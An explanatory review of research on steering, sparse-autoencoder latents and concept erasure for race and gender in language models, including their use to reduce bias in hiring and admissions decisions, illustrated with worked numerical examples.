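Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, built separate vectors for gender, race and religious bias, mostly from StereoSet. When they added these vectors, the model refused to answer, so they also subtracted a vector for refusal. The race vector then produced stereotypes about religion, including an answer that portrayed a Muslim man as a terrorist. The race and gender vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the chat model and much lower in the base model,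 which had not been trained as an assistant. Both models received the same texts in the same format, so the format alone can't explain why the vectors were more alike in the chat model.

In their work on Dialz, Siddique and colleagues asked a Mistral model for a story about a stereotypical Black man, and it began one about an intimidating man from inner-city Chicago. When they applied the "race" vector from StereoSet, the model instead explained why such portrayals are harmful. If the vector had changed the man's race, we would expect a story about a man of another race. Over 50 prompts about race, the vector lowered the average stereotype rating given by GPT-4o from 7.1 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale.

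In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique and colleagues contrast instructions instead, such as telling the model to be very accepting or very prejudiced before it writes about women's rights. Both prompts are about women, so gender cancels again. They made separate vectors for nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age and disability, and chose the texts for each vector by how much those texts improved accuracy on the matching part of BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal bias. The average of all nine vectors did better than the specialized vector in 19 of 27 comparisons across three models. On the race questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 80.7 per cent to 84.1 per cent with the race vector and to 86.8 per cent with the average. If the race vector's effect depended on race in particular, mixing it with eight others should have weakened it. The improvement suggests that the vectors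 mostly share a general direction for prejudice.

Li and colleagues take their contrast from BBQ. In one example, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old had a meeting, and the question is who forgot about it. One prompt ends with the stereotyped answer, the 58-year-old, and the other with "Not enough information". Both people appear in both prompts, so age cancels out when the activations are subtracted. The vector may also contain a general preference for declining to answer, which would help on any question the text doesn't answer. They reduce the risk of overusing the vector by applying it only when a separate classifier detects bias in the activation.

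Such vectors can help make a model less prejudiced, but they can't show whether the model would have treated an applicant differently if the applicant were a woman, because applying them doesn't make the applicant any more female.

### Adding, projecting out and clamping

Researchers can apply the vector in several ways. Let v̂ be the vector scaled to length 1, so that h · v̂ is the position of the activation h along the vector. Let m be a neutral point, which on the graph paper is (3, 3), the midpoint between the two clouds. The table shows what each operation does to an average "he" sentence and an average "she" sentence when the vector is (4, 2).

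| Operation | Formula for the new activation | "He", from (1, 2) | "She", from (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding half the arrow | h + ½v | (3, 3) | (7, 5) |
| Projecting out | h − (h · v̂)v̂ | (−0.6, 1.2) | (−0.6, 1.2) |
| Clamping to the midpoint | h − ((h − m) · v̂)v̂ | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Mirroring | h − 2((h − m) · v̂)v̂ | (5, 4) | (1, 2) |

Adding the direction tests how the model would have answered if the text had contained a fixed amount more of whatever the direction tracks. The result depends on where the text started. The same addition moves the "he" sentence to neutral and the "she" sentence well past the average woman, so describing both as "made female" would be a mistake.

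Projecting out shows how the model would have answered if texts didn't differ in their position along the arrow. The two sentences end up at the same point, but that point lies further towards "male" than the average "he" sentence, because zero in the model's activations has no special connection with gender. Cyberey and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their gender vector to a task where the model fills in a missing pronoun. Most of the sentences lay on the female side of zero, including many for which the model preferred a male pronoun. Projecting out the vector therefore corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. The results improved after they subtracted the average activation of a sample from the new task.

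Clamping to the midpoint avoids this problem by moving every text to a chosen neutral position. This tests what the model would have answered if the text gave no sign either way. Cyberey and colleagues use the average of their neutral texts as m, then add λv, where λ runs from −1 to 1, to test what the model would answer with the activation at position λ, whatever the text indicates. To choose the length of v, they compare how widely texts spread along the arrow with how widely the model's female-minus-male scores spread. If positions run from −9 to 9 and scores run from −0.9 to 0.9, then v is 10 units long, and λ = 0.5 corresponds roughly to a score of 0.5.

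Mirroring tests how the model would have answered if the text had indicated the other gender just as strongly. Of the four, it is the closest to swapping "he" and "she" in the text. In the pronoun task, Cyberey and colleagues found that doubling the correction after the adjustment produced nearly a mirror image of the original results.

None of these operations separates features that the arrow has combined. For example, a man in a caring job is at (1, 7) on the graph paper. He is 2 units closer to "male" than the midpoint and 4 units warmer, and these differences cancel along the arrow (4, 2). Clamping therefore leaves him at (1, 7), as masculine as the average "he" sentence. It moves a woman in the same job from (5, 9) to that same point.

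The model now treats this man and woman identically, which is enough for someone who only wants to remove a difference in treatment. But clamping hasn't made their gender values neutral. The two people who fixed the printer are at 3 on the gender axis, while the two in caring jobs are at 1. If a later layer uses gender, clamping has introduced a difference between printer repairers and carers that is unrelated to their work.

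### When steering is unreliable

A vector can have the intended effect on average and the opposite effect in many individual cases. Braun tested this with Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. For about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely. This share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behavior.

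Braun found two warning signs that a researcher can check before steering. One is disagreement among the pairs. If the differences within pairs point in many directions, their average describes few of them well. The other is overlap between the two sets along the arrow, which Braun measured as

d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within a set

The "he" and "she" averages are about 4.5 apart along the direction. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of each set gives d′. If the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 4.5 and the sets barely overlap. If it is 4, d′ is only about 1.1. Steering worked better where d′ was high and the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

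More data did not solve the problem. For most behaviors, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a stable vector, whether or not it steered well. Changing the prompts did not help much either. Braun tried seven ways of presenting the same contrast, such as adding instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but none of the seven was clearly best, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviors. The tests did not include race or gender, so anyone who steers along either should report how many individual decisions moved each way as well as the average.

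The vector may also change the answer without changing the property it is supposed to represent. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A vector meant to improve their handling of contradictions can be made by contrasting the cases they got right with those they got wrong. Almost every right answer was "contradiction" and almost every wrong one was "entailment", so the vector mostly captured a preference for one label over the other. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis did not help, and steering with it cut accuracy to 44.2 per cent on the pairs where one sentence did follow from the other.

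If a researcher extracts a vector by contrasting a model's fair hiring decisions with its unfair ones, and nearly all the unfair ones are rejections, the vector will mostly make the model say Yes. The paper suggests balancing the Yes and No answers in both sets or removing the part of the vector that directly favors one label.

The strength of the push can also cause problems. In *It's How You Ask*, the text stayed coherent when answers were pushed to be more hesitant at a strength of 15, but it broke down under larger pushes. Ekin and Gandelsman found that a weak push barely changed an image and a strong one altered other attributes, so they wrote a procedure that searches for a usable range for each concept. Reporting an effect at only one strength doesn't show whether the model was still functioning normally.

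A reliable vector can still combine several features. In the printer example, every pair differs by (4, 2), so the pairs agree perfectly even though a third of the combined movement is warmth. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes a more direct test of what a vector contains. The test applies the vector to many instructions, has a language model name the most prominent concept that steering added to each answer, and measures how similar those descriptions are. This would reveal a vector that adds femininity to one answer and formality to the next, but it could miss one that adds both femininity and warmth every time, because the descriptions would all be alike.

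## What race and gender directions contain and what they miss

Contrasting two sets of texts about race always produces a vector that researchers can call "race", whatever it contains. By contrast, a sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone specifying a property in advance. Researchers can then check whether any of the directions tracks race, and what else activates it.

### Sparse autoencoders

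A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary neural network that breaks activations down into simpler ingredients. Researchers train it on many activations from one layer of a language model. It turns each activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the longer list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction. If only two latents are active on a text, at strengths 3 and 0.5, the rebuilt activation is

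h ≈ b + 3d₁ + 0.5d₂

Training penalizes the autoencoder for using many latents at once, which researchers hope will make the latents match concepts people recognize.

There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so researchers usually show another language model the texts that activate a latent most and ask it for a label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that such a label depends only on when the latent is active, not on how it affects the model's output. They count part of a model as representing a concept only if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input and changing it changes the concept's role in the output.

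### A latent for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for representations of race in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used autoencoders with about 16,000 latents at each model's middle layer. The texts were hospital discharge summaries for adults who had described themselves as Black or white, and only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. For each summary, the researchers recorded each latent's highest level, then trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's race from those levels.

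In both models, the latent that best predicted that a patient was Black had a label about African American ethnicity. Using its level alone to pick out the Black patient from a random pair of one Black and one white patient would be right about 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 72 per cent in the larger one, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Labels based on general text were often misleading, so the researchers wrote new ones from the clinical notes. For example, a latent labeled as vehicle repairs was active on heart valve replacements. The race latent was active on the words "Black" and "African American", as expected, and on preterm labor and high blood pressure in pregnancy, which are more common among Black patients. It was also active on mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. A latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model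 from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern.

To find out whether the latent affects the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace increased it while the models read 500 short accounts of hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race first, then answer Yes or No and explain their reasoning. Ahsan and Wallace did the same with latents for white people.

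| Model | Latent increased | Answers that named that race | Change in share of Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Black | 100% | +0.51 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | White | 80% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Black | 78% | +0.80 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | White | 100% | +0.09 |

The explanations never mentioned race, although the first line of the answer did. In one example, before steering, the smaller model answered that the note didn't mention race and that the patient wasn't at risk. After steering, it described the patient as African American and answered Yes, citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who read only that explanation wouldn't know that race had changed the answer.

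Two details of the method make the size of the effect hard to interpret. The researchers used 100 other notes to choose a strength for each push that gave many Yes answers without garbled text, so the figures of 0.51 and 0.80 come from pushes selected partly for their effect on the answer. The comparison with white patients is also uneven, because the researchers had to use latents from later layers. In the middle layer, the latents that were active on "white" as a race were also active on phrases like "white blood cell".

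The latent had a clear effect on a simpler task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. The smaller model made 88 per cent of patients with a history of cocaine abuse Black. Setting the latent to zero reduced this to 46 per cent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64 per cent. The larger model made 99 per cent of patients with uterine fibroids Black. This share fell to 73 per cent with the latent set to zero and to 84 per cent with the instruction.

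The results were much weaker when the models had to judge a particular patient. Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also asked whether patients in invented cases that differed only in race and name should get pain medication. The patient's race affected the models' preference for Yes over No in all five tests, although on pain medication the smaller model favored Black patients. Ahsan and Wallace then set every latent they could find for race or ethnicity to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other. This changed the models' preference for Yes or No by at most 2.9 per cent and slightly narrowed the racial gap in two of the five tests. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four.

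Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more spread out in these tasks and more entangled with medical concepts. If so, removing it would also remove information a doctor needs.

### What the latent represents

Steering made patients seem more belligerent, and there are two possible explanations. The latent might combine being Black with violence and crime, in which case increasing it changed both race and violence. Or it might track only the race that the model attributes to the patient, and later layers might associate that race with danger, in which case the result would reflect a prejudice in the model.

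Both explanations satisfy the two conditions that Ronge and colleagues adopt. The latent is active when a note mentions that a patient is Black, and increasing it changes the race the model outputs. Neither condition requires the latent to be inactive otherwise.

The activity on "incarceration" also doesn't show whether the latent represents only race. If the model treats imprisonment as evidence that someone is Black, that word would activate even a pure race latent. A researcher could test between these explanations by stating the patient's race at the start of the note, before any mention of prison. The table uses invented activity levels to show what we might then expect.

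| Start of the note | Latent for attributed race | Latent for race and crime |
|---|---|---|
| African American man, admitted from home | 10 | 10 |
| African American man, admitted from prison | 10 | 14 |
| White man, admitted from home | 0 | 0 |
| White man, admitted from prison | 0 | 4 |
| Man, admitted from prison | 4 | 4 |

The fourth row distinguishes the two latents. When the note records that the man is white, prison is no longer a reason to think he is Black, so a latent for attributed race should stay at zero. The two latents look the same in the last row, and more than 95 per cent of the discharge summaries were like that row because they didn't mention race.

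A second experiment could find where in the model the association with violence arises. The researcher would train classifiers to detect violence from activations, one at the steered layer and others at later layers, using notes in which violence was equally common among Black and white patients. If increasing the latent raises the classifier's output at the steered layer, the latent's own direction contains information about violence, because no later layer has run yet. If the output rises only several layers later, those layers derived the information about violence from race.

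Another useful test would be to write "African-American" into the note, without steering, and then ask about belligerence. In the other clinical tasks, changing the stated race shifted the log-odds of Yes by at most 0.51, which can move the probability of Yes by at most about 13 percentage points. Steering raised the share of Yes answers by 51 and 80 points. Because the questions were different, this is only weak evidence that steering did more than indicate to the model that the patient was Black.

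Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might object to calling the incarceration response a contaminant, because they think unequal policing is part of what race is. The experiments would still show whether the model can treat a patient as Black without treating him as violent.

One can also try to remove other concepts from the direction before using it. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, studied a model playing the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. Ma extracted a vector from "male" to "female" and removed its overlap with vectors for the experiment's other variables, such as age and how the game was described. This isolates gender only from those variables. If the model associates women with generosity and generosity isn't one of the variables, the resulting vector could still increase giving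 directly.

A search for a race latent can also fail in a model where a steering vector for race works. The vector that *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* built from names could turn almost all of Gemma 3's mortgage approvals for applicants with white names into denials. Yet the latents that differed most between applications with Black and white names had no recognizable connection with race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* suggests that either race is spread over many latents or the autoencoder, with about 16,000 latents, was too small. Size may not fully explain the failure, since Ahsan and Wallace found a race latent with autoencoders of the same size in smaller models. But their notes sometimes contained the words "African American", while the mortgage applications contained only names, and an autoencoder could have a latent for those words without having one for the race a name implies.

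### Effects outside the target

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of whether a latent's label predicts what it does. It examined 29 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic calls features, that related to social bias or political ideology. Anthropic varied the strength of each one and measured bias with BBQ, the set of questions mentioned earlier. The model kept most of its general knowledge within a moderate range of strengths, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

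A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" was active on discussions of gender bias. Turning it up from the bottom to the top of the moderate range increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age. Similarly, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while the feature about immigration increased them by 3.9 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict its effects.

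Two other features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias that BBQ measures. Like the vectors that track prejudice in general, they reveal little about how the model represents any particular group.

Later studies found similar problems in other models. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic results with open autoencoders for Llama 3.1, but found that the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing latents with similar themes. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses. Steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped answers in the original models but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned ones, a difference that an overall bias score can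 hide.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

A direction can also leave out much of what a model has learned about gender. Researchers first saw this clearly in word embeddings, older representations that give each word one fixed list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took an embedding that had learned 300 numbers for each word from Google News and ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher were among those at the male end.

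"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" presents a method for removing gender stereotypes from word embeddings while keeping the meaning of words like "queen" and "brother". The method separates words that are gendered by definition from words that ought to be neutral. It builds a gender direction from ten pairs such as "she" and "he", then removes each neutral word's component along that direction. It also makes each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs like these. The method therefore depends on first deciding which words may keep their gender.

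Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also link neutral words to each other. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67 per cent of its association with "softball" to gender. The figure was about zero for "pitcher", which has an obvious connection with softball.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information was left after the removal. They took the 1,000 neutral words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original embedding and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 99.9 per cent of the time before the removal and 92.5 per cent of the time afterwards. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

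A classifier trained on 1,000 of the most gendered words identified the original gender of 88.9 per cent of 4,000 others after the gender direction was removed, compared with 98.3 per cent before. This is expected if gendered words differ in many ways at once, because removing one of 300 directions leaves most distances between words almost unchanged.

The remaining clusters could do harm even if they aren't about gender. One could argue that they aren't, since nurses and caregivers do similar work, and Bolukbasi and colleagues meant to keep associations of that kind. But a résumé classifier that learns from past biased decisions could mark down the whole cluster of words around "nurse" without using the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg were mainly worried about systems like this.

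### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

Gonen and Goldberg then worked with Shauli Ravfogel and others on a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection, described in *Null It Out* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated these steps because gender information can be spread across several directions.

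Each round removes more of the model's representation. *LEACE* (2023) reports an attempt to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT, a small language model. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing. After that much removal, it's hard to tell whether a change in the model's behavior comes from losing the concept or from losing other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the difference between the two groups' averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the older method and disturbed other relationships between words less.

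*LEACE* explains why averages matter so much. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so a group's average score is simply the score of its average activation. The paper proves that linear classifiers can't learn anything about gender from the activations exactly when men and women have the same average activation. Its own method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

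r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part associated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The method subtracts that part from the original activation.

Erasing more than necessary can make a concept look more important than it is. In the LEACE paper, erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a less precise method. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect.

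The invented example of gender and warmth shows what the guarantee covers. Suppose there are equally many men and women, and every woman is at 5 on the gender axis and every man at 1. As before, 80 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men have caring jobs, which add 5 to warmth. The averages are (5, 8) for women and (1, 3) for men. To make them equal, LEACE subtracts (2, 2.5) from every woman and adds it to every man, so everyone ends up at 3 for gender. Warmth changes as follows:

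| Person | Warmth before | Warmth after |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a caring job | 9 | 6.5 |
| Woman in another job | 4 | 1.5 |
| Man in a caring job | 7 | 9.5 |
| Man in another job | 2 | 4.5 |
| Average woman | 8 | 5.5 |
| Average man | 3 | 5.5 |

A linear classifier trained in the usual way would learn nothing about gender from these numbers, yet guessing "woman" whenever warmth was above 5.5 would be right 80 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the standard penalties used in training, and those grow with the size of an error. The correct guesses are 1 unit on the right side of the line and the wrong ones are 4 units on the wrong side, so the gains and losses cancel out.

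*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a later classifier with more than two possible answers can also recover an erased attribute, even if the classifier is linear. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, and the LEACE researchers doubt that any practical method could hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation.

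### What erasure removes along with gender

In the example, LEACE removed the whole gap in average warmth, including the 3 units that came only from the mix of jobs. It had to, because a classifier could have used any remaining difference to predict gender.

The same applies to every correlate that a linear classifier can detect. If more women than men are nurses, the method has to make the average reading for "nurse" the same for both groups. It can do this only by making women look less like nurses, men look more like nurses, or both.

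Matching the overall averages also created a new difference. Among people in caring jobs, the men now seem warmer than the women, at 9.5 compared with 6.5. Anyone who knows a person's job can therefore still work out their gender. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score depends only on the job and averages C for caring jobs and O for others, whatever the person's gender. The averages for women and men are then

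women = 0.8C + 0.2O

men = 0.2C + 0.8O

These are equal only if C equals O, in which case the score no longer carries any information about the job. So whenever job and gender are associated, exact erasure must either remove the linear information about jobs or leave gender detectable among people with the same job.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, where 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without a tube. After they erased the tube with LEACE, a classifier that saw only the erased data was worse at detecting tubes than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so an ordinary check would have found nothing wrong. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a classifier could still detect the tube. They found similar leakage across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, though they did not test race.

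*LEACE* reports a related problem with gender. The researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used them to predict each person's profession. They measured how much more often the classifier recognized, say, female nurses as nurses than male nurses. Across professions, the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When they retrained the classifier on the erased data, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose again to 0.158. Erasure makes the average representations of men and women equal overall, but the gap compares men and women within the same profession, where their averages can still differ.

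He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each task group instead. In the example, everyone in a caring job would have a warmth of 8.6 and everyone else 2.4, regardless of gender. Women would still average 7.4 and men 3.6, because more women have caring jobs. This version suits someone who considers the difference in jobs legitimate information, much as Chiappa and Gillam regard the choice of department at Berkeley. Someone who considers it part of the discrimination would want to erase it too, and would have to accept losing some information about jobs.

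## Removing race and gender from hiring and admissions decisions

Erasure methods such as LEACE remove any information a classifier could use to predict gender, even if the model never uses it in its decisions. Fair screening of applicants by a language model mainly requires neutralizing the information that does affect its decisions. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for that information in two small models. They reduced some racial gaps, but the representation of race they found often stopped working when they rewrote the prompt. Karvonen and Marks had more success taking race and gender directions from invented scenarios and applying them to real résumés.

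### Copying what a name conveys

Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B invented university and job applications. Each university application listed the applicant's GPA, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. The applicant's name was the only cue to race, and the researchers drew it from lists of 100 white, Black, Latino and Asian names.

In one example, Gustavo applies to the University of Michigan with a GPA of 3.69, seven clubs and three recommendation letters, and the model outputs No. Changing only the name to Mei changes the output to Yes. The name must therefore affect the model's activations.

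Researchers can test for that effect with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activation for one input, the source, into the model's run on another, the target. The target is Gustavo's application, and the source is a much weaker application from Mei to Harvard, with a GPA of 1.73, two clubs and no letters. If the researchers copy only what the name conveys, the answer for Gustavo should change to Yes, but if they also copy Mei's grades, it will probably stay No.

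The formula for the new activation is

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

H(t) is the target's activation and H(s) is the source's. P keeps the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace, a set of directions treated together, and P⊥ keeps the rest. Suppose the horizontal axis of the graph paper shows the effect of the name and the vertical axis shows qualifications, with Gustavo at (1, 6) and Mei at (4, 2). Copying only Mei's horizontal value moves Gustavo to (4, 6) and leaves his qualifications unchanged.

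In a real model, nobody knows in advance which directions to copy. Distributed alignment search finds them by trial and correction:

1. Put the source's name on the target's application, run the model normally and record its answer. The intervention should produce this answer.
2. Restore the original name, copy the part of the source's activation that lies in a candidate subspace, and see what the model answers.
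3. Adjust the subspace to make the recorded answer more probable, and repeat with other pairs.

Nguyen and Tan trained the subspace on about 2,000 pairs for each task, then tested it on new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which copying the activation gives the same answer as changing the name. They balanced the pairs so that guessing would score about 50 per cent.

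For Gemma, accuracy reached 85 per cent in admissions and 84 per cent in hiring, using 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. Both results came from the last position in the prompt, just before the model answers. At the end of the name, accuracy reached only 66 per cent. The highest accuracy for LLaMA was about 72 per cent.

### What the subspace learns

Nguyen and Tan call the result a race subspace, but they trained it to reproduce the effect of a name. If a model rejects Deandre because it associates the name with poverty, the subspace has to encode that association to reproduce the effect. Changing Gustavo to Mei also changes the applicant's apparent gender. Half the names on each list were male and half female, so many of the training pairs probably changed both race and gender.

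The subspace could also leave out part of what the model represents about race. If a model makes the same decisions for Asian and white applicants, the search may not find a subspace that distinguishes them, even if the model represents them differently.

One could test whether the subspace carries gender as well as race by swapping names within a race. If copying the subspace from a Latina applicant's run to a Latino applicant's run has the same effect as changing the name, the subspace carries both.

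### Averaging and deleting the subspace

Nguyen and Tan tried two operations to make the decisions fairer. Race averaging replaces the part of each activation inside the subspace with its average over applicants of all four races. Race projection deletes that part.

They measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications four times, each time with a name associated with a different race. They counted Yes as 1 and No as 0, took the standard deviation of the four answers, averaged it over all applications and multiplied by 100. This bias score is 0 if the name's race never changes the answer, and 50 if two races always get a Yes and the other two always get a No. The table shows Gemma's bias scores and its acceptance rates in per cent.

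| Task and operation | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, unchanged | 13.54 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Hiring, unchanged | 8.55 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Hiring, projection | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

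The last row has a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect in both tasks, so this failure may have little to do with race. Removing a quarter of an activation can easily damage a model, and zero isn't a neutral value. Averaging keeps the activation closer to its usual range.

Averaging made the acceptance rates in hiring almost equal, but the bias score was still 5.31 because it counts individual decisions that change with the name, even when those changes cancel out across applicants.

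In admissions, instructions worked worse than either operation. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its bias score to 19.60 and lowered the acceptance rate by 25 points. Several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone.

The results for LLaMA were much weaker. In admissions, averaging lowered the bias score from 14.20 to 9.58. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84, as the acceptance rate for white names rose from 50 to 84.5 per cent and the rate for Asian names fell from 83 to 19.75 per cent. Averaging gave every applicant the same values inside the subspace, so the rest of the activation must still have carried information from the names.

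### From one prompt to another

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether Gemma's admissions subspace also worked on hiring prompts, on admissions prompts with the applicant's details in a bulleted list, and on prompts that stated the applicant's race instead of giving a name.

| New setting | Bias score before | After averaging | Change in acceptance rate | Best result from a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
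| Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4 points | 3.95, deleting random dimensions |
| Bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37 points | 6.52, deleting random dimensions |
| Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | +21 points | 5.05, averaging the whole activation |

They count only hiring as a success. With the bulleted list, the score fell mainly because Gemma rejected almost everyone. With stated race, averaging the whole activation did about as well as averaging the race subspace. The hiring result is also weaker than it looks, because deleting random dimensions at that layer reduced the score almost as much and changed the acceptance rate similarly.

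Transfer between prompt formats also depended on its direction. A subspace trained on bulleted lists reduced bias in ordinary sentences from 10.94 to 6.44 and hardly changed the model's acceptance rate. Nguyen and Tan find this puzzling because the format seems unimportant. But the prompts differed in more than format, since the list prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

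### Real résumés and realistic employers

Karvonen and Marks tested models on 111 résumés from information technology workers. With a short prompt that included a warning against discrimination, the models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions, they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent.

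These details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favor of Black and female candidates. The gaps appeared in open models and in commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They remained similar in size after the removal of one possible cause, the language about diversity that the prompt included from Meta's careers page.

To remove the gaps in the four open models, Karvonen and Marks derived race and gender directions from scenarios that Alex Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model to test for discrimination. They used the difference in means, dividing each component by how much it usually varies. They then clamped activations to the midpoint along both directions at every layer and word position.

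Clamping brought the average gap below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. These averages cover four versions of the warning against discrimination, and some individual results were worse. Under one version, Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, projecting out the directions instead of clamping them left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, much as projection had ruined hiring decisions in the smaller Gemma.

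Clamping also changed how selective the models were. With names on the résumés and Meta's description in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent, while Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. An employer could restore the old number of interviews by changing the threshold for a Yes, but would then need to recheck the gap.

Later studies found gaps in the same direction but didn't test the edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on résumés from the same dataset. Most favored women and candidates with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 points. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which had reduced the gaps in some earlier experiments. The paper cites Karvonen and Marks for the claim that representations of race and gender cause these gaps, so its own results aren't separate evidence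 for that claim.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models invented profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3 points and four showed no clear gap. Such differences between models could explain why two studies of different models found gaps in opposite directions.

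Removing names from résumés is a simpler remedy than editing activations. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a Japanese setting, removing names eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women, while telling the models to ignore gender failed in all five. But a college or club can still reveal race or gender, and removing all such details could make a résumé useless.

### Why the two studies disagree

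The studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Nguyen and Tan also tried exact swaps between admissions and hiring, which worked poorly even where averaging reduced the bias. They explain that averaging only has to disturb part of the representation, whereas a swap has to insert the right value. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gap shrank, which is easier to achieve than an exact swap. Their success shows that the same edit can help in many settings, but the models might still represent race somewhat differently in each.

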